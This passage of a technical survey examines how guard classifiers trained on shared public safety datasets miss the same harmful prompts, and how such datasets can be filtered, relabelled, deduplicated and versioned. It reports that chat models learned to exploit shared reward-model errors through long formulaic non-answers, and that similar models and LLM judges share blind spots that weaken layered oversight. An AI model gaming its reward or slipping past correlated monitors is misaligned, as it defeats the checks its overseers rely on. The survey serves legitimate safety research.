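Most of this new material still starts from WildGuardMix. Neuwinger and colleagues' training collection has 1.8 million prompts derived from 2,500 English ones, so any harm missing from those 2,500 is missing in all 44 languages. Each prompt is also still a single request.

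## Whether models trained on the same data fail on the same inputs

If WildGuardMix lacks some kind of harmful request, every guard trained on it may let that kind of request through. A developer who put two of these guards around one chat model would gain little from the second. This is plausible, but testing it requires counting the prompts that both guards miss, because accuracy and F1 describe only one guard at a time.

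### How often two guards miss the same prompt

Suppose one guard misses a share $p_1$ of harmful prompts and another misses a share $p_2$. Give each prompt a 1 if a guard misses it and a 0 if the guard catches it, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two guards' scores. The share of harmful prompts that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If the misses are independent, $r$ is 0 and only the first term remains, so two guards that each miss 10% of harmful inputs both miss the same 1%. With $r = 0.5$, the second term adds $0.5 \times 0.09$, or 4.5 percentage points, and both guards miss the same 5.5%.

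| Correlation $r$ | Harmful prompts that both guards miss | Share of the first guard's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A second guard is still useful at $r = 0.5$, but it catches half as many of the first guard's misses as an independent guard would.

The same formula applies to harmless prompts that two chat models wrongly refuse. Suppose each model refuses 10% of nurses' questions about overdoses. A nurse who tries both gets no answer to 1% of the questions if the refusals are independent, and to 5.5% if $r$ is 0.5. Now suppose each model answers 10% of harmful requests. Someone who tries both gets an answer to 19% of them if the failures are independent, but to only 14.5% if $r$ is 0.5. Correlated errors weaken layered guards and leave more harmless questions refused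 by both models, but they also make it harder to find a model that will help with a harmful request.

Published miss rates give little information about how often two models miss the same prompts. On the WildGuardMix test, Islam and colleagues' guard missed 13.4% of harmful prompts after training on WildGuardMix and 12.1% after training on Aegis 2.0. The share of harmful prompts that both versions missed could be anywhere from 0% to 12.1%. It would be 1.6% if their misses were independent and 7.2% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

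### Errors that existing language models share

The largest studies of shared errors use general knowledge and reasoning questions instead of harmful prompts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

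In a regression on the Hugging Face leaderboard data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Models from different companies may therefore be less independent than they appear.

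The regression has no variable for training data, so it can't show what a shared dataset contributes. The agreement measure is also uninformative for guards that choose between "safe" and "unsafe", because two guards that both err on a prompt must give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is closer to a case where every model fails on the same input. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With language models, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections are not errors, because any good ranking would put poorly suited applicants low.

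Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that works for guards. It has the form of kappa, but its chance level is the agreement expected if the two models erred independently at their actual accuracies. Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful prompts and jointly miss 5.5% agree on 91% of them, counting shared catches and shared misses. Independent guards would agree on 82%, so the measure is $(0.91-0.82)/(1-0.82) = 0.5$. It equals $r$ whenever the two miss rates are equal.

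Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Errors became more alike as accuracy rose. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty explains little of this trend. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Developers usually add public preference and safety data during instruction tuning, so shared data could be part of the reason. But instruction-tuned models also have other things in common, and Goel and colleagues call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

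Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models in pairs. To account for wrong answers that nearly every model is prone to, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often each pair's wrong answers to a question would match. They measured how similar the two models' writing was by how well a program could compress their texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086, still above chance, for the least similar. They studied finished models, so they can't say whether differences in training data caused the differences in writing.

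### Experiments that change the training data

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, came closer to testing the claim directly. They trained small classifiers on records about people, including German credit contracts and a US census survey. Each classifier predicted something different about the same person. For example, one predicted whether a loan was a good risk, and another whether it was above a certain amount. In one version of the experiment, all the classifiers trained on the same records, while in the other, each trained on its own sample of the same size from the same source.

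Bommasani and colleagues divided the share of people whom every classifier got wrong by the share that independent errors would produce. The two guards with $r = 0.5$ would have a ratio of 5.5. Classifiers trained on the same records generally had higher ratios than those trained on separate samples, although in some settings their ratios were the same or lower. Error rates were almost identical with shared and separate training data, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

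The gap closed as the samples grew, because two large random samples from one source are nearly alike. The experiment therefore measures variation from random sampling. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix also differ in who wrote the prompts and what rules the judges followed, and collecting more items the same way would not remove those differences.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses mathematically the role of chance in which examples a training sample contains. If a kind of request makes up a share $q$ of everything users ask, a random sample of $N$ requests contains none of that kind with probability $(1-q)^N$. When $q$ is one in 10,000 and the sample has 10,000 requests, the probability is 37%. Every guard trained on a sample that missed this kind of request would have no examples of it to learn from, even if the guard's overall accuracy were high.

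If three teams each drew a separate sample of 10,000 requests, all three samples would lack that kind of request only 5% of the time. A single shared sample of 30,000 would lack it equally often, so the benefit comes from having more data. Lowering the probability from 37% to 1% would take 4.6 times as many requests as the original sample. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this kind of increase in data.

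A guard can miss a prompt because of randomness in training or because of gaps in its training data. If it misses the prompt only with some random seeds, a second guard trained on the same data with a new seed may catch it. A new seed won't help if the data contains nothing that would help a guard classify the prompt.

Omissions in safety datasets are harder to fix because the datasets are not random samples of what users ask. If a harm is not on the makers' list of categories, collecting ten times as many prompts in the same way will probably still leave it out.

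Image recognition research offers some evidence about the effect of training on different kinds of datasets. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared a standard image classifier with others of similar accuracy and counted the images that only one of the two got right. The count was lowest when the models differed only in random seed. It rose with different settings, then a different architecture, then a different training objective, and was highest with a different dataset. Many of the models trained on a different dataset also had a different objective, so the effect of the dataset alone is unclear.

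CLIP, which had learned from images and text from the web, was better than the standard classifier at recognising man-made objects but worse at recognising things in nature. A guard trained on chat logs and one trained on model-written prompts might complement each other in the same way.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 image models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* and found that most made similar mistakes, including models trained with quite different objectives. One possible reason is that many of the models were trained on the same dataset, ImageNet.

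An insurer that covers many AI products could face many claims at once if the products fail together. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, who work for the reinsurer Munich RE and the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, simulated three situations:

- Developers train different algorithms on the same data. The tests used house prices, small images and sentences from financial news.
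- Developers use the same algorithm and housing data, but each leaves out a different variable.
- Developers fine-tune the same pretrained model on different datasets.

Errors were correlated in all three situations. In the first, every pair of algorithms had positively correlated errors on house prices. On the images, logistic regression's errors correlated only weakly to moderately with those of the other algorithms, so training on the same data doesn't guarantee strongly correlated errors. In the third, Li and colleagues compared average error rates rather than errors on individual inputs, so the result shows that a weak base model tends to do badly on several tasks. They did not compare these results with those of models trained on other data and scored on the same test, so it's unclear how much of the correlation came from sharing a dataset.

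For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained reward models on part of the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. To see what the base model contributes, they pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs but disagreed on new answers. Two models with different pretraining seeds, each picking the best of 16 answers, chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more, so some of their shared errors came from the base model.

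They then trained chat models to score well with a group of five reward models, hoping that individual errors would cancel out. This worked better when the five had different pretraining seeds, but some errors remained because all five made them. For example, all the reward models gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question, and the chat models learned to overuse formulaic answer formats. These shared errors could come from preferences in the HH-RLHF data, but the reward models also had the same architecture and were pretrained on the same collection of web text.

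There is less evidence on safety classifiers. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compares several kinds of classifier trained on WildGuardTrain, all using the internal activations of one Gemma model as input. On other datasets they had high recall and low precision, which suggests a common tendency to flag too much. But low precision is normal when harmful items are rare, as they are in ToxicChat, one of the test datasets. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on one dataset of safety judgements mostly did not generalise to two others. Neither result shows how often the classifiers failed on the same inputs.

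### Other reasons for shared errors

Some prompts are hard for any guard. Suppose one harmful prompt in ten is well disguised, and each of two guards misses 74% of these and 3% of the rest. Each guard then misses about 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both guards miss the same 5.6% of harmful prompts, and $r$ is 0.5. Hard prompts alone can produce all of the correlation in the earlier example, even if the guards share no training data.

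In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attribute 71% of the association between safeguards other than the guard model to case difficulty. This share fell by about half with a second chat model.

Researchers can correct for the difficulty of each prompt, but estimating difficulty from the miss rates of other guards trained on the same dataset will remove the effect they want to find. A prompt may be hard for all of these guards because the dataset has nothing like it. Human disagreement about the prompt, or the errors of guards trained on unrelated data, would be a better measure.

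A common base model is another possible cause of shared failures. Several of the guards described earlier start from Llama models, and two guards built on the same model may both fail to understand the same slang. But a common base model can also reduce shared errors. Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, and the classifiers trained from scratch shared more errors than those built on CLIP. The team suspects that CLIP's broad pretraining kept the classifiers built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

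Classifiers built on CLIP with its weights frozen shared more errors than classifiers that adjusted the weights. If the same holds for text, probes on a frozen language model may share more errors than guards fine-tuned from it.

Mistakes by the judge that labels a test can make guards appear to share errors. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, two guards each misclassify 5% of the items, and all of these mistakes are independent. Each guard appears to be wrong on 9.5% of items, and both appear to be wrong on 4.75%. The apparent correlation is 0.45, although the guards' real errors are unrelated. Most of the apparent joint errors are mislabeled items that both guards classified correctly.

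Shared errors can also go undetected when the judge makes them too. Kim and colleagues found that language-model judges overrate less accurate models because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. If GPT-4 labelled both the training data and the test, two guard models that had learned the same GPT-4 mistake would both be marked correct.

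### An experiment that would isolate the dataset

A search found no experiment that varies only the safety dataset and counts the errors the models share, though one may exist. Islam and colleagues came close with three versions of one guard model, but they reported each version's error rates separately, and the labels in each of their three main tests came from the same project as one of the training sets.

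A fuller experiment would go as follows:

1. Choose one base model and fix the training settings.
2. Train guards on BeaverTails, on WildGuardMix, and on a third dataset with new prompts and different annotators. Aegis is a poor choice for the third because many of its prompts came from Anthropic. Each training set should have the same number of items and the same share of harmful ones. The guards should classify answers, because BeaverTails has no labels for prompts alone.
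3. Train each guard with several random seeds, and train some on separate halves of one dataset.
4. Write a test with prompts that appear in none of the training sets. Have several people label the answers under a policy that none of the datasets' makers wrote.
5. On a separate set of labelled answers, adjust each guard's threshold until it misses 10% of the harmful ones, so that the joint miss rates are comparable.
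6. Count the harmful answers that each pair of guards misses, then repeat everything with a second base model.

Each kind of pair leaves different reasons for shared misses.

| Pair of guards | Possible reasons for shared misses |
|---|---|
| Same items, same base model, different seeds | Individual training items, the way the dataset was made, base model, hard cases, judge |
| Separate halves of one dataset, same base model | The way the dataset was made, base model, hard cases, judge |
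| Different datasets, same base model | Base model, hard cases, judge |
| Same items, different base models | Individual training items, the way the dataset was made, hard cases, judge |
| Different datasets, different base models | Hard cases, judge |

The difference between the first and third rows measures the effect of sharing a dataset. If pairs in the first row jointly miss 7% of harmful answers and pairs in the third row miss 4%, sharing the dataset adds three percentage points to the joint miss rate. If the two rates are equal, a developer who wants a useful second guard would do better to change the base model. The last row does not completely rule out shared training data, because base models from different companies may have learned from much of the same web text.

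The test has to be large to tell similar correlations apart. With 750 harmful answers, a correlation of 0.5 would give about 41 joint misses and a correlation of 0.4 about 35, but chance alone could move either number by about six. With 5,000 harmful answers, the numbers would be 275 and 230, and chance could move each by about 15. Adding 5,000 harmless answers would show whether the guards also wrongly flag the same ones. If three people each spent a minute on each of the 10,000 answers, labeling would take 500 hours and cost $7,500 to $10,000 at the wages assumed earlier.

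## Correcting, mixing and versioning public safety data

Developers can improve the data they share without waiting for that experiment, by filtering or relabeling items, removing overlapping prompts, and adding data from other sources. Each repair has a drawback, usually less training data or results that are harder to compare with earlier work.

### Filtering with a single judge

For PiKacHHU, Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. The table gives the results as numbers of pairs. The discarded counts are approximate because they come from published percentages.

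| Pairs | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 43,452 | 49,388 | 92,840 |
| Kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) | 10,931 (11.8%) |
| Discarded, both answers unsafe | 35,600 | 2,400 | 38,000 |
| Discarded, both answers safe | 800 | 42,200 | 43,000 |
| Discarded, chosen unsafe and rejected safe | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Judging the answers cost less than the rest of the work. People would need about 3,100 hours to label 185,680 answers at a minute each, which would cost $46,000 to $62,000 at the wages assumed earlier. A small commercial model costs far less.

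The larger drawback is the loss of data. Only about 1,000 of the nearly 82,000 discarded pairs ranked an unsafe answer above a safe one. The others still recorded which answer was less harmful or more helpful. A developer who doesn't need every pair to teach refusal could remove just those 1,000 and keep 99% of the data.

A small dataset also has few examples of rarer harms. Malware and cyberattacks account for 2.1% of the training prompts in PiKacHHU, or roughly 150 pairs. After standard DPO, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in the other categories. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the models gave no harmful answers to prompts about child sexual abuse, the rarest category. The original pairs may have had the same imbalance before filtering.

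Anyone who trains on PiKacHHU also trains on GPT-4o-mini's mistakes as a safety judge. When Kumar and colleagues compared its judgments with human labels, it missed 13 of the 112 answers that people had labelled unsafe. Such misses matter more when most answers in a dataset are unsafe. If 900 of 1,000 chosen answers are unsafe and the judge misses one unsafe answer in ten, it passes 90 unsafe answers along with the 100 safe ones, so nearly half of the answers it passes are unsafe.

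In that example the judge would flag 81% of the chosen answers, close to the 82.2% it flagged in PKU-SafeRLHF. Many of the "safe" chosen answers that PiKacHHU took from PKU-SafeRLHF could therefore be harmful. A person could check this by labeling 200 of them, in under four hours. The HH-RLHF part is less likely to have this problem, because the judge flagged few of its chosen answers as unsafe.

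A judge other than GPT-4o-mini would have produced a different dataset. On the 200 answers in that check, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people 93% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 91%, Llama Guard 2 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 82%. Publishing the verdicts on all 92,840 pairs, including the discarded ones, would let other developers apply a second judge or a less strict filter.

### Removing pairs or reversing them

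Filtering is one of several ways to clean preference data. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each method, they trained Llama 3 8B with SFT and DPO on the cleaned data and compared it with the same model trained on the original data. GPT-4o judged which model gave better answers, and a separate reward model scored the answers.

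Some methods look for pairs that seem mislabeled, then remove them or swap their two answers. The table gives the average reward for four such methods, where higher is better.

| Pairs treated as wrong | HH-RLHF: removed | Reversed | PKU-SafeRLHF: removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 6.00 | – | 6.32 | – |
| GPT-4o scores the rejected answer higher | 6.11 | 5.77 | 6.93 | 5.75 |
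| Smallest gap between the two answers' scores, from reward models trained on the same dataset | 6.33 | 5.25 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
| More than half of six public reward models prefer the rejected answer | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| All six prefer the rejected answer | 6.28 | 6.84 | 3.27 | 3.20 |

Removing flagged pairs beat reversing them in seven of the eight comparisons. One likely reason is that these methods sometimes flag pairs that were labeled correctly. If 60% of a method's flags are right, reversing 1,000 flagged pairs leaves 400 wrong preferences in the data, while removing them leaves none.

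Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best reward on both datasets. Cleaning with a single GPT-4o judge did little for HH-RLHF, where the resulting model won or tied 49% of comparisons, compared with 73% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li asked GPT-4o to score the two answers, whereas Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each was safe, so these results are only indirect evidence about PiKacHHU.

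The results for PKU-SafeRLHF are also erratic. Removing the pairs that all six reward models reject halved the reward, yet removing all the pairs that a majority rejects, including those same pairs, raised it by a third. Training runs probably vary a good deal, so small differences in the table mean little. The second method also has an advantage, because Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result.

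The study suggests that a small dataset can be enough. One method keeps only the 6,000 prompts that a tagging model rates most complex, and models trained on them won or tied 76% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 78% on PKU-SafeRLHF. These rates don't measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show which method makes models safest.

### Rebuilding pairs from safety labels

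BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF have safety labels, so developers can ignore the original preferences and pair a safe answer with an unsafe one. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, did this to train small add-on modules that rewrite harmful answers. Each training example needs a prompt, a harmful answer, a corrected answer and the type of harm. They built the examples as follows:

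1. In BeaverTails, they grouped the answers by prompt, dropped prompts without both a safe and an unsafe answer, and made every possible safe–unsafe pair.
2. In SafeRLHF, which has two answers per prompt, they kept the prompts where one answer was safe and the other unsafe.
3. IBM's guard model Granite Guardian assigned each example a type of harm, such as social bias or violence.

This gave 24,447 examples from BeaverTails and 31,612 from SafeRLHF. Unlike Kumar and colleagues' filter, this method relies on the annotators to decide which answers are safe, so it keeps their mistakes, and pairing can multiply them. For example, a prompt with three answers labelled safe and three labelled unsafe produces nine pairs, and one wrong "safe" label spoils three of them.

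Judging by the number of examples, Campbell and colleagues seem to have used the smaller BeaverTails release, in which one annotator labelled each answer. If each label is right about 90% of the time, as estimated earlier, both labels are right in about 81% of pairs. In the larger release, a majority vote among three annotators would raise that share to about 94%.

The relabelling step also affects how to read their results. A classifier that decides which module should correct an answer scored an F1 above 80%, but that score was measured against Granite Guardian's labels. It indicates how well the classifier reproduces those labels, which may differ from the labels people would choose.

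Another option is to train on the safety labels without making pairs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains its cost model only on harmful and harmless labels, and reports about 92% agreement with human safety judgements. Unlike the rankings in PKU-SafeRLHF, these labels don't directly show which of two harmful answers is worse.

### Relabelling under a stated policy

A relabelled dataset isn't necessarily more accurate than the original. When Suleymanov and colleagues reassessed PKU-SafeRLHF answers under the MLCommons safety standard, the labels that changed were mostly on borderline answers that had been labelled safe but gave, in a neutral tone, facts that could help someone cause harm. They conclude that the changes reflect a difference between policies rather than random noise. Anyone who publishes such labels should therefore name the policy and keep the old labels beside the new ones.

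Jiang and colleagues' configurable reward model takes the policy as input along with the conversation, so its training data needs a correct label under each new rule.

For each conversation, a language model writes one rule that the answer breaks and one that it doesn't. Adding the broken rule to the policy makes the answer unsafe, so no person has to label it.

To vary how strict a rule is, a model lists types of violation within a category, sorts them by severity and writes stricter and looser versions of the rule. The strict version should flag everything that the loose one flags, but the models didn't always write the rules as asked. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept a pair of versions only if a statistical test gave 95% confidence that the strict one flags more than 95% of what the loose one flags. This takes at least 59 conversations that the loose version flags, even if the strict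 one flags them all, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. The researchers read 100 of the accepted pairs and agreed with the intended order in 85.

The table shows F1 for the full model and for a version trained without the rules written for each conversation.

| Test | Without new rules for each conversation | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 95.3 | 95.3 |
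| CoSApien (200 prompts with unusual policies) | 81.5 | 94.6 |
| DynaBench (543 items with varied written policies) | 69.2 | 75.8 |

The new rules made no difference on the two familiar tests, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, but helped considerably when the policy changed. Tests on those two datasets alone would have missed the benefit. The repair required no new human labels, and training took one pass through the data on eight GPUs.

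The original datasets still influenced the model. It flagged 84.3% of BeaverTails answers that broke one rule. When Jiang and colleagues deleted that rule from the policy, the model flagged 71.8% of them. The rate fell to 13.5% only when they replaced the rule with one that allowed the content. A developer who just omits a BeaverTails category from the policy will therefore still get many flags for it.

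They also used the model as the scorer when training a chat model for five special settings, including a film studio and a game developer. The resulting chat model had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness in every setting with both training methods. With reinforcement learning, that gain came from greater helpfulness, and its safety score was lower in all five settings than when an ordinary Llama model was the scorer. A developer with strict safety requirements may not want that trade-off.

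### Finding and removing shared prompts

A developer needs a measure of similarity to find reworded prompts. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined prompts from seven sources, including BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and removed near-duplicates before testing 15 reasoning models. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two prompts combined.

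The prompts "How do I scare a dog" and "How do I scare a dog that barks nightly" share six of their nine distinct words, so their similarity is 6/9, or 0.67. "What would frighten next door's terrier?" asks much the same thing but shares no words with either prompt, so its similarity to both is 0.

A pool of 43,000 prompts, about the number left after filtering, has 924 million possible pairs. MinHash avoids comparing them all. It gives every word a random number and records the word with the lowest number in each prompt. The probability that two prompts have the same recorded word equals their Jaccard similarity. Over 128 rounds, each with new random numbers, the two dog prompts should match in about 85.

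The program then divides the 128 recorded words into groups, for example 16 groups of eight, and compares only prompts that match on an entire group. With these settings, it would find almost all pairs with a similarity of 0.9 but only 47% of pairs with a similarity of 0.67. Smaller groups would find more of the less similar pairs but require more comparisons. This matters for BeaverTails because it includes some of Anthropic's questions with extra context, like the second dog prompt.

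Removing prompts with similar wording can also discard useful data, such as one request from each of Wu and Wei's pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Comparing only prompts with the same safety label would avoid this.

When the same prompts appear in the training and test sets, developers can remove them from either one. Lu and colleagues removed them from the test set, which required no retraining but left 804 BeaverTails prompts instead of 1,000, making the margin of error about 12% wider.

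Removing repeated text from training data may do little harm. Lu and colleagues had too little safety material for their experiment, so the model saw it about 2.3 times. They also trained a copy that saw it once. During DPO, refusals on XSTest fell by 35.7 and 35.3 points for these two copies, compared with 51.2 points for the copy trained on web pages.

### Mixing sources

The evidence is mixed on whether training on several datasets is better than training on one. *GSPR* (2025) trained a guard model on Aegis and WildGuardMix, then added SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, then other sources. Performance generally improved with each addition. But the tests came from the same dataset families as the training data, so part of the gain may come from learning each family's definitions.

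Two other studies found less benefit. In *GuardReasoner* (2025), training on a mixture of the usual guard datasets worked about as well as training on WildGuardTrain alone. Adding written reasoning to the training examples helped more, raising F1 by 6.3 points for a one-billion-parameter model. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding data from the PolicyGuardBench benchmark to the guard's training raised its score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, with only minor gains on two others.

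The choice of training dataset may matter less for guards that write out their reasoning. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained the same Llama model on reasoning examples built from Aegis 2.0 or WildGuardMix and found comparable performance. But in Islam and colleagues' comparison, the reasoning guard built on that Llama model scored 4.8 points lower on the WildGuardMix test after training on Aegis 2.0, close to the 6 points their own guard lost.

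Data that differs from what the developer already has seems to help most, as the few real chat prompts in WildGuardTrain did on ToxicChat. A developer should therefore check where a new dataset's prompts, answers and labels came from before adding it.

When Kumar and colleagues built a second training set from BeaverTails, which had 16,140 prompts, they excluded prompts already in their existing data and kept only those with both safe and unsafe answers. This left 4,617 prompts, so a developer who had simply combined the datasets would have greatly overestimated how many new prompts were being added.

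### Why corrections don't reach existing models

PiKacHHU is a separate dataset, so anyone who downloads PKU-SafeRLHF or HH-RLHF still gets the original pairs. Models trained on the originals don't change either, unless their developers find the corrected copy and retrain them. Datasets containing items copied before a correction also keep the old versions unless their developers update them. If Anthropic fixed a prompt in HH-RLHF, the copies in WildGuardMix and the translations in PolyGuard's data would not change.

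Published corrections to a dataset can easily be overlooked. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues published a method that changed 6.96% of the BeaverTails labels. Two years later, Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox's guard on 99,481 BeaverTails examples with the original labels. If the same percentage applies, the 2023 method would have changed about 6,900 of those labels, though not all of the changes would be improvements.

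Knowing a dataset's name isn't enough to identify which data a model learned from. *Suan* (2026), *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) and *DOG-DPO* (2026) are all papers on preference training that use PKU-SafeRLHF. The table compares their descriptions of the dataset with those in other papers.

| Described by | Name | Size given |
|---|---|---|
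| Ji and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | 166,800 preference items and 265,000 labelled answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Safe-RLHF | 83,000 pairs |
| Kumar and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | 43,452 pairs |
| *Suan* | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | About 27,000 samples |
| *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | 10,000 samples |
| *DOG-DPO* | PKU-SafeRLHF | More than 330,000 samples in 14 categories |

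The size and the number of categories in the last row match BeaverTails, not PKU-SafeRLHF. Papers also use different portions of HH-RLHF. *Suan* uses 50,000 of the roughly 160,000 pairs, and *DOG-DPO* uses only part of the harmlessness data.

Hugging Face keeps the history of each dataset and gives every saved state, called a revision, its own identifier. A developer who pins a revision by giving its identifier when loading the data will always get the same files. Kumar and colleagues list the exact Hugging Face names of their starting models but only general names and licences for the source datasets, so another team could filter a different release and get a different number of pairs.

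Published papers don't make clear whether the makers of the four datasets have corrected them since release. At least one faulty HH-RLHF pair, about a senator's home address, was still in circulation when Kumar and colleagues built PiKacHHU. The revision history on each dataset's page would show when its files changed, but not why a label changed.

For each corrected item, a change log could record the old label, the new label, the date and the reason, such as an annotator's mistake or a change in policy. Developers could then look up which of their training examples had changed and decide whether to retrain. An accidental or deliberate change to an upstream file would affect every developer who later downloaded it without pinning an earlier revision.

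Merged copies also need to keep the documentation of their source data. HH-RLHF has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but PKU-SafeRLHF has a Creative Commons licence that forbids it. About 64% of the pairs in PiKacHHU come from PKU-SafeRLHF. A company that wants to use only the rest needs to know the source of each pair.

Models need similar records. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a model was trained on last, because this affected how many refusals their models lost during DPO.

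### Keeping results comparable with different training data

To keep results comparable, researchers could share only the test and let each team choose its own training data. This would require a few rules:

- The test has new prompts and independent labels, like the 10,000-item test proposed earlier for measuring shared errors.
- The organisers fix the test's revision and keep part of it private. Each team searches its training data for the public prompts and reports what it finds, and the organisers can run the models on the private part.
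- Teams publish their model's output for every test item. If the organisers later correct a label, anyone can recalculate the old scores without running the models again.
- Each team also trains its model once on a pinned reference dataset, such as one revision of WildGuardMix, with the same settings as on its own data.

The reference run separates the effect of the training method from the effect of the data. Suppose a new guard scores 88 when trained on the team's own data and 84 when trained on the reference data, while an older guard trained on the reference data scores 83. Of the five-point gain, one point comes from the new method and four from the new data. Kumar and colleagues' 45 main training runs took 450 to 600 GPU-hours, including evaluation, so one more run of that size would take 10 to 13 GPU-hours and cost about $30 to $40 at the price assumed earlier.
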